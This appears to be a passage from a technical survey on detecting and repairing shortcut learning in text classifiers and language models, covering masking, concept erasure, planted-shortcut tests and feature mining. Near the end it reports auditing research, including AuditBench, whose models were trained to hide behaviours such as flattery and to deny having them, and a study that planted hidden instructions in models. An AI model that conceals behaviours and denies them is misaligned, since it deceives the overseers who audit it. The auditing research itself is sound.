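Three people then judged whether each word really determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. On SST-2, the share of the top 50 words they confirmed as shortcuts rose from 2% after the first step to 32% after the third. It rose from 18% to 56% on Yelp restaurant reviews and from 78% to 100% on Amazon kitchen reviews, where many of the words were brand names such as "Pyrex".

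Even the confirmed words need rechecking, because some may be legitimate evidence of sentiment. The SST-2 list, for example, includes "recycled", which is a fair complaint about a plot. The search also needs a second dataset and can miss a shortcut that both datasets share.

Masking the confirmed words made little difference to sentiment classification. When the researchers masked them in the training data, a classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on SST-2, and one trained on SST-2 fell from 84.3% to 84.1% on electronics reviews.

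The researchers also tried masking on a classifier that predicts from a biography whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. An earlier team had removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the classifier to rely on gendered words. The search ranked nine of twelve such words, including "she" and "mr.", in its top 50.

| Masking | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap | Overall accuracy |
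|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.5% | 5.5 points | 97.5% |
| In use only | 92.3% | 96.4% | 4.1 points | 94.8% |
| In training only | 93.3% | 92.4% | 0.9 points | 92.7% |
| In both | 94.5% | 99.1% | 4.6 points | 97.3% |

Masking the words only in training nearly closed the gap, but only because accuracy for women fell by seven points, while accuracy for men did not rise. When the words were masked in both training and use, accuracy recovered and most of the gap returned. The classifier had no access to the masked words in that case, so the remaining gap must have another source.

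Proxies could explain this, but so could physicians being easier to recognise than surgeons, since most of the women in this collection are physicians and most of the men are surgeons. Accuracy on female surgeons alone would be a better test.

A related repair replaces every nationality word with one token, such as NATIONALITY. The model can then no longer treat Portuguese and Italian restaurants differently, but it can still react to the token, which can spread the penalty across all nationalities instead of removing it. Suppose that another 1,500 restaurant reviews mention other nationalities, and that 20% of them come from the complaints site, as in the whole collection. The token then occurs in 700 complaints and 1,300 general reviews, which together average 3.30 stars. A prediction based on the token alone therefore rises from 2.40 to 3.30 for Portuguese restaurants but falls from 3.60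 to 3.30 for the others.

### Disabling learned features

In a neural network, one internal feature may respond to many words. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people switch such features off. The researchers used small networks with 30 features each. For every feature, they drew a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most and asked ten people which label those phrases supported. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers disabled it and retrained the last layer.

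This worked well on posts about Christianity and atheism, where the networks had learned the names of people who often posted about atheism. Disabling about half the features lowered macro-F1 on similar posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on web pages from 0.731 to 0.799.

The method failed when the aim was to stop networks from treating harmless texts about women as abusive. Disabling the features that people had voted against made the gender bias worse. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". When one person disabled every feature involving gendered words, 18 of 30 on average, the bias mostly fell, but macro-F1 dropped by 4% on the original data. The method also scales badly, since the standard version of BERT has 768 features before its final layer.

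### Erasing a direction

Erasure removes a concept from the list of numbers that represents a text inside the model. The method LEACE relies on a result proved in *LEACE* (2023). No linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess exactly when texts with the concept and texts without it have the same average representation. LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Subtract the overall average and rescale the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally.
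2. Find the direction u in which the two groups' averages differ, and subtract each text's component along it: x − (u · x)u.
3. Undo the rescaling and add the overall average back.

For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and a text's rescaled representation is (3, 1), its component along u is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along u. The rescaling ensures that LEACE changes the representations as little as possible. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to compute the averages, so the later layers of a network, which are not linear, may still recover the concept.

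Refitting the classifier after erasing a feature can also bring back much of the bias. *LEACE* reports a test in which BERT predicts people's professions from their biographies. The test measured bias as the typical difference, across professions, between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier got right. Erasing gender reduced this difference from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158.

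He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that erasure of this kind has a limit when the concept and the label are associated. Take toxic comments and mentions of an ethnic group, and suppose that a linear score averages m₁ for toxic comments and m₀ for harmless ones, whether or not they mention the group. The average score of comments that mention the group then differs from that of other comments by

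[P(toxic | group mentioned) − P(toxic | group not mentioned)] × (m₁ − m₀)

LEACE forces this difference to be zero. If the group appears more often in toxic comments, the first factor is not zero. Then m₁ must equal m₀, and the score can't separate toxic from harmless comments, unless the score depends on the group within each label.

Suppose that 60% of comments about the group are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments, and that the score averages 1 for toxic comments and 0 for harmless ones. Subtracting 0.5 from the score of every comment about the group lowers the group's average from 0.6 to 0.1, the same as the average for other comments. But toxic comments about the group now average 0.5, while other toxic comments still average 1, so a filter would miss more of the abuse aimed at that group.

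He and colleagues therefore propose equalising the averages separately within each label. They tested this on images, including chest X-rays, where it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE.

Erasure can also remove information that a model should keep. "Plumber" suggests a man only by stereotype, whereas "waitress" refers to a woman by definition. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to erase the stereotype from Llama models without losing the definition. In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98, and a one-unit rise in its factual score multiplied them by 19.02. LEACE reduced these figures to 0.88 and 7.68. Their method, SPLICE, which preserves the link between the representation and the information to keep, reduced them to 0.82 and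 13.43. But they prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions after refitting a linear classifier without penalising large weights.

The most encouraging results come from models that were not retrained after the edit. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen job candidates. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between otherwise identical candidates, in favour of Black and female candidates, despite instructions not to discriminate. They found the directions for race and gender in four open models and set each text's position along them to the midpoint between the groups. The differences usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%.

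The edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the directions using other texts. It can therefore handle proxies that deleting names would leave behind, at least if the model represents them in the same way. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the positions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

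Another approach, which doesn't require a list of words, limits how far training can move a model from its pretrained state. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) shows why this can help. Before the model was trained on toxic comments, the words closest to "Canada" inside it were the names of other countries. Afterwards, they included "hypocrisy" and "stupid".

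The researchers altered a set of Amazon reviews so that "book" was associated with positive reviews and "movie" with negative ones. A model trained normally on this set had 53.3% accuracy on unbiased reviews containing these words. Penalising changes to the pretrained model's parameters raised this to 91.3%, compared with 95.6% for a model trained on unbiased data. But the approach relies on a sound pretrained model, so it would not fix an association that came from pretraining.

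### Choosing between removal and resampling

Removing a word makes the prediction independent of it, while balancing the labels only makes the word uninformative on its own. Removal is right by Eisenstein's criterion when changing the word could never change the correct label, as with the country in "This film was filmed in Afghanistan".

Even then, a word list can match too many words. The DistilBERT film-review model ignores capital letters, so a list of countries and nationalities would also match "turkey", meaning a flop, and "polish", meaning refinement.

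Removing a word loses information when the word's meaning depends on its context. Without "problems", a model can't recognise "no more problems" as praise. The languages a candidate speaks reveal ethnicity, but some jobs require particular languages. Deleting asthma from the hospital records would hide a real risk.

Negation in sentence pairs is even harder to handle. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports that removing negation from the representation significantly hurts performance, and that balancing the data does not make models equally accurate on examples with and without negation.

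The two remedies also require different knowledge.

| | Removal | Resampling by source |
|---|---|---|
| What one must know | That the word never matters, and which proxies it has | Where each text came from |
| What the data must contain | Nothing in particular | Enough texts with the word from each source |
| If the cause is pretraining | Can still work | May do little |

Resampling can fix proxies that nobody has noticed. With the weights from the restaurant example, 0.25 for complaints that mention "Portuguese" and 4 for general reviews that do, the average for "bacalhau" is

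(320 × 0.25 × 2 + 80 × 4 × 4) / 400 = 3.6

After weighting, reviews that mention "bacalhau" have the same average rating as all other reviews, so the word no longer predicts a low rating. The weighting works because the word is equally common in the "Portuguese" reviews from both sites. If only the complaints mentioned it, "bacalhau" would still predict a low rating.

The restaurant company knows where each review came from, so it should reweight the reviews by source. For the film-review model, nobody has established why Afghanistan scores so low. Masking country names during both training and use is a better first step for that model because it doesn't depend on the cause, although related words such as "Kabul" would remain.

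### Checking the repaired model

An auditor can first check whether a simple classifier can predict the removed word from the remaining text, as Leininger and colleagues did for gender. In the restaurant reviews, "bacalhau" alone would give an AUC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. A high AUC means that proxies are available, but the audited model may not use them. To test whether it does, the auditor has to extract the rules again and edit the suspected proxies out of real texts.

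These edits must remove the information, not just the word. Ravuru and Srivastava told GPT-4o that swapping a flagged word for a near-synonym did not count as removal. By the same standard, replacing "Portuguese" with "from Portugal" would test very little.

The auditor should also compare predictions within each label, because equal overall averages can hide a difference among toxic comments or among harmless ones. Texts in which the removed word had a legitimate use, such as reviews that call a film a turkey, are also worth testing. These checks need repeating if anyone later refits even the last layer, because refitting nearly doubled the gender difference in the LEACE experiment.

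## How often the method finds a shortcut, and what it misses

Checking a repaired model, like most of the tests before it, starts from a pattern that someone already suspects. It can't show how many shortcuts nobody has noticed. To estimate that, researchers plant a shortcut and see whether a method, or a person using it, finds it. Two rates describe the result:

detection rate = planted shortcuts found / shortcuts planted

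false-alarm rate = sound cases flagged / sound cases examined

The false-alarm rate matters because a method could catch every shortcut by flagging every prediction. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) shows the trade-off for classifiers that take both an image and a text. Its method flags predictions that rely unusually heavily on one of the two. With a strict threshold, it flagged 73.8% of the predictions driven by planted text, with no false alarms. A looser threshold increased detection to 81.0%, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two datasets.

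The way researchers plant a shortcut also affects how easy it is to find. DISCO's perfect detection rate on one dataset was for fixed strings inserted into 80% of the training texts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which evaluates a training method and not a detector, includes a more realistic shortcut, created by selecting texts so that an existing pattern is correlated with the label, without inserting anything. Many sampling artefacts arise this way.

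### Planted words

A planted shortcut is a fair test only if the model really uses it. In 2021, Google Research built this check into a test of methods that rank the words in a text by their importance to the prediction:

1. Invent tokens that occur nowhere in the data, insert them into copies of existing texts, and let the tokens determine the labels of those copies.
2. Train one model on the data with these copies and another on the original data.
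3. Test both on new texts in which only the tokens predict the label.
4. Have each method rank the words in these texts, and count how often the planted tokens come first.

The models trained with the copies got at least 99.7% of the new texts right and the others got 50%, so the planted tokens must have decided the predictions. Each shortcut was a single token, a token that counted only if a second one was present, or a pair whose order determined the label. The table gives the share of top-ranked words in the IMDB film reviews that were planted tokens.

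| Method | Model | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | BERT | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| Gradient size | LSTM | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 100% | 35% | 81% |
| LIME | BERT | 99% | 77% | 71% |
| LIME | LSTM | 100% | 66% | 80% |

An LSTM is an older neural network that reads a text word by word. Gradient size measures how much a prediction changes when a word's internal representation changes slightly. A second method multiplies the gradient by that representation. LIME hides random words in one text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the original model's predictions.

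No method was best for both models, and methods that worked on single tokens did not always work on pairs. On toxic comments, a reader using gradient size with the LSTM would have had to check an average of 26 words to find both the token and its context. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of measuring its size cut the share to between 34% and 46%. In one real film review, gradient size ranked "eastwood" as the most important word and LIME ranked it as the least important, so an auditor who suspected a shortcut involving that name could have found evidence for or against it.

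### When nobody knows what to look for

Google Research's test assumes that someone is examining texts that contain the planted token. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used images to study the harder case, where the shortcut is unknown. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

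People who weren't warned about possible shortcuts gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. None of these groups clearly rejected it. Among people who were warned, only those who saw the results of a concept test rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. This test measures how much a concept chosen in advance, such as stripes, influences a prediction, so it works only for concepts someone has thought of.

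The heatmaps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap resembled one that highlighted only the hospital tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.41 to 0.81 for models that ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations.

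A heatmap can reveal a tag only if the inspector happens to open a picture that has one, whereas a rule list summarises the whole collection. An auditor can read "Afghanistan" → negative without opening any of the 50 reviews that mention the country, but only if the list includes that rule.

### Behaviour planted in language models

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Bias in LLMs?*, tested whether it does. Five language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1) explained thousands of topics in climate, health and gender equality. Each model also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, such as how common it is on the web and how positively people write about it. A program used these ratings to decide which hidden instructions to send. There were three sets of instructions:

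- **One property:** write one short sentence if the topic scores 4 or less for being common, and at least three long paragraphs otherwise.
- **Two properties:** make the length depend on how common and how positive the topic is, and use sceptical, negative language for topics that score 4 or 5 for positivity.
- **Three properties:** do the same, but also write convolutedly if the topic scores 1, 3 or 5 for being interdisciplinary.

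Sovrano then applied several methods to the ratings and to measurements of the answers, such as length, subjectivity and readability. SHAP scores the importance of each property but produces no rules. RuleFit grows many small decision trees, treats each path through a tree as a candidate rule, and uses a regression to choose among them. RuleSHAP, Sovrano's own method, combines the two. It makes properties with high SHAP scores more likely to enter the trees, then chooses the rule weights w that minimise

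½ Σᵢ (vᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ(uᵢ))² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ| / ρⱼ

Here vᵢ is a measurement of answer i, such as its length, and uᵢ contains the ratings of its topic. The value of rⱼ is 1 if rule j matches the topic and 0 if it doesn't. The second sum is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and α sets its strength. Dividing by ρⱼ, the average importance of the properties in the rule, makes the penalty smaller for rules about important properties. For the same weight, the penalty on a rule with an importance of 0.4 is a quarter of the penalty on a rule with an importance of 0.1.

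The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a planted rule 1 point if it comes first in the output, half a point if it comes second, and so on. One instruction can affect several measurements, so Sovrano counted 14 planted rules per model, or 70 in all. The published scores imply that the methods ranked this many of them first:

| Hidden instructions | Rules planted | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
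|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Two properties | 25 | 8 | 18 |
| Three properties | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 70 | 22 | 40 |

RuleSHAP did best on GPT-4o, where it found 11 of the 14 rules, and worst on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it found 5. Counting the rules it ranked second to tenth raised its score by at most 0.12 for any model, so looking past the top-ranked rule would have helped little. A single decision tree found none of the 70 rules across the five models. SHAP's scores are not directly comparable because it ranks properties rather than rules, but in three of the five models it did not rank the right property first for the simplest instruction.

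The third set of instructions was the hardest, only partly because of the odd scores. It includes every rule from the second set and adds one per model. RuleSHAP ranked 18 of the 25 earlier rules first without the added rule, but at most 12 with it, so one behaviour can hide another.

The score may overstate how many rules the method misses. It counts only exact matches, and many of the rules extracted from GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly right but had the wrong thresholds. Sovrano also treats every planted rule as present because the program sent the instruction, but if the model didn't follow it, there was no rule to find. In the smaller Llama, the correlation between a topic's interdisciplinary score and the difficulty of the prose was only 0.06, so that model may have ignored the instruction.

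In other ways the test was easy. The eleven properties included all those that triggered the hidden instructions, so the methods could describe every trigger. None of the properties could have expressed a trigger such as a country's name. The models were also instructed to show the behaviour instead of learning it from biased data, so 40 out of 70 does not estimate how many learned shortcuts RuleSHAP would find.

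*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI agent tries to identify the behaviour with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that use other models to write varied prompts for the suspect model, and less well with tools that look inside the model. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. The detection rate for one kind of training may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

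### Shortcuts that look sensible

Auditors can overlook even a top-ranked rule if it agrees with common sense, as the link between "nobody" and contradiction does. No one has measured how often this happens, but Sovrano's RuleSHAP results for models without hidden instructions show how it could. GPT-4o used simpler language for common topics and wrote longer answers about technical ones. Most readers would consider both appropriate, although Sovrano warns that the simpler language could mean the model oversimplifies.

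Another rule for GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama was that interdisciplinary topics get more complicated prose. This rule sounds just as natural, but its correlation was only about 0.05, and Sovrano says the effect may not be real. A strange rule with so little support would probably have prompted someone to check it.

Testing every strong rule, surprising or not, would avoid this. But each test needs a set of edited texts, and the auditor would lose the main advantage of looking for surprises, a narrower search.

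### Topic, style and language

Other shortcuts never become rules because no particular word expresses them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, looked for shortcuts based on what a review discusses, such as food or music. ChatGPT marked which reviews mention each concept, and agreed with human labels 90.4% of the time on the one concept they checked. For a concept c, they measured

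bias = (accuracy on positive reviews with c − accuracy on positive reviews without c) − (the same difference for negative reviews)

Suppose a model is right on 90% of both positive and negative reviews that don't mention music. Among reviews that mention music, it is right on 95% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones. The bias is 5 − (−7) = 12 points, yet accuracy on a balanced set of reviews that mention music is 89%, only one point lower than on reviews that don't.

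A version of DistilBERT trained on IMDB had a bias of 12.1 points for music. Its accuracy was 88.9% with music and 91.6% without. For the style of shoes in Amazon reviews, the bias was 11.6 points. For the other ten concepts, it was between −0.9 and 3.7 points.

The measure doesn't prove that the concept caused the errors, because negative reviews that discuss music might be harder to classify. The researchers got stronger evidence by changing the training data. In one set of restaurant reviews, they removed every review that mentioned food unless it was positive, and the bias for food rose from −0.7 to 14.9.

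They also tested whether a few words could explain the bias. For eight concepts, they masked the ten words most associated with each and retrained the model. The average size of the bias fell only from 4.9 to 4.4 points, and for the colour of shoes it rose from 1.4 to 5.9. Adding reviews written by ChatGPT to balance the labels reduced the average to 2.7. A food shortcut can depend on "salsa", "burger" and hundreds of other words, with the rule for each word too weak to notice.

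A 2026 experiment shows how easily a model can learn the wrong property of a whole text. Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to tell Spanish code from English prose. The model could have learned to do this by recognising either code or Spanish. When the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the texts by language.

The researchers repeated the experiment with pairs drawn from 37 properties, including formality, sentence complexity and lying. They gave each property a strength, similar to a chess rating, and used the difference between two strengths to predict which property a model would learn. The prediction was right for 92.4% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate the strengths. Language was among the strongest properties, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore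 easily learn something else that the lies in its training data have in common. AI software ran most of the experiments, and the researchers think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, though they are fairly confident in the overall result.

Word rules would probably expose the Spanish shortcut, because dozens of rules such as "para" → code would look absurd. A preference for formal prose or complex sentences would be much harder to detect from such rules.

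One way to find shortcuts that word lists miss is to allow other kinds of pattern, as UNMASK does with patterns written in code. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse chatbot answers, nine of the ten leading patterns in one part concerned length, formatting or other features that no word list could express. But code can't easily recognise a topic or a style. In another part, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the data contained no shortcut or one that their code could not describe.

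Another response is to use a model's internal states, as J-Miner does. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a collection of texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of 61,521 features each text activated. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's internal numbers into separate concepts. A feature can represent a text's tone or language as well as its subject.

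In one test, the researchers hid ten texts with unusual combinations among 990 ordinary ones. The combinations were Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The features revealed all three combinations. A language model looking for correlations in the same texts found them only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. However, these correlations are in the data, and a classifier may or may not use them.

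### Faults that the test data share

If the test data share a shortcut with the training data, a model that relies heavily on it may still have good average accuracy. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues compared ordinary text classifiers with generative ones, which learn what texts with each label look like. When a shortcut based on writing style or demographic terms was easy to use, purely generative classifiers had competitive average accuracy but much lower worst-group accuracy.

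Testing a model on data from another source can expose a shortcut if the misleading pattern is absent there or predicts a different label. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT trained on MNLI scored 80.1% on SNLI, which has similar shortcuts, but did little better than guessing on HANS, where word overlap is misleading. Ravuru and Srivastava add that a second dataset rarely lacks the pattern if people wrote and labelled both datasets in the same way.

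But HANS was built to test an existing suspicion about word overlap, so this reply works best after the auditor has found something to suspect from the rules. For the Spanish-code model, a similar test would require collecting English code and Spanish prose, which an auditor would be unlikely to do without some reason to suspect the language.

### Too many rules to read

A method can also find a shortcut that nobody notices in the output. The number of rules RuleSHAP returned ranged from 943 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2,316 for GPT-4o. At one minute per rule, the GPT-4o list would take almost 39 hours to read. The problem is worse for Jiang and colleagues, whose 61,521 features can form about 1.9 billion pairs.

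A program ranks pairs of features by how surprising their association is. It keeps pairs with a high NPMI, the measure of association that DISCO uses, and discards those whose descriptions have similar meanings. For example, it drops "dog" and "pet", which go together for an obvious reason, but keeps Croatian and emojis.

The method worked on the training data of Tulu-3, a language model based on Llama 3.1. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and answers, features for mathematics and lists in the prompt were associated with a feature for "hope" in the answer. Jiang and colleagues read the matching examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems included "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data did not find this pattern.

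Tests on new prompts confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. It did so most often for problems that had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even when the problem was about programming. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training examples, though it is unclear whether Tulu-3's developers wanted their model to copy it.

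Someone still needs to review the results of an automatic ranking. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* scores words by how spurious they appear and lists high-scoring ones that human annotators confirmed. For toxic comments, the list includes "Canada" and "witches", which are plainly suspicious, but for film reviews it includes "not" and "problem", which can be valid evidence of a complaint.

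Ranking by surprise also makes sensible-looking shortcuts harder to find. A filter that drops the pair "dog" and "pet" because their meanings are close could drop "nobody" and "contradiction" for the same reason, so a reader who might have questioned that rule would never see it.
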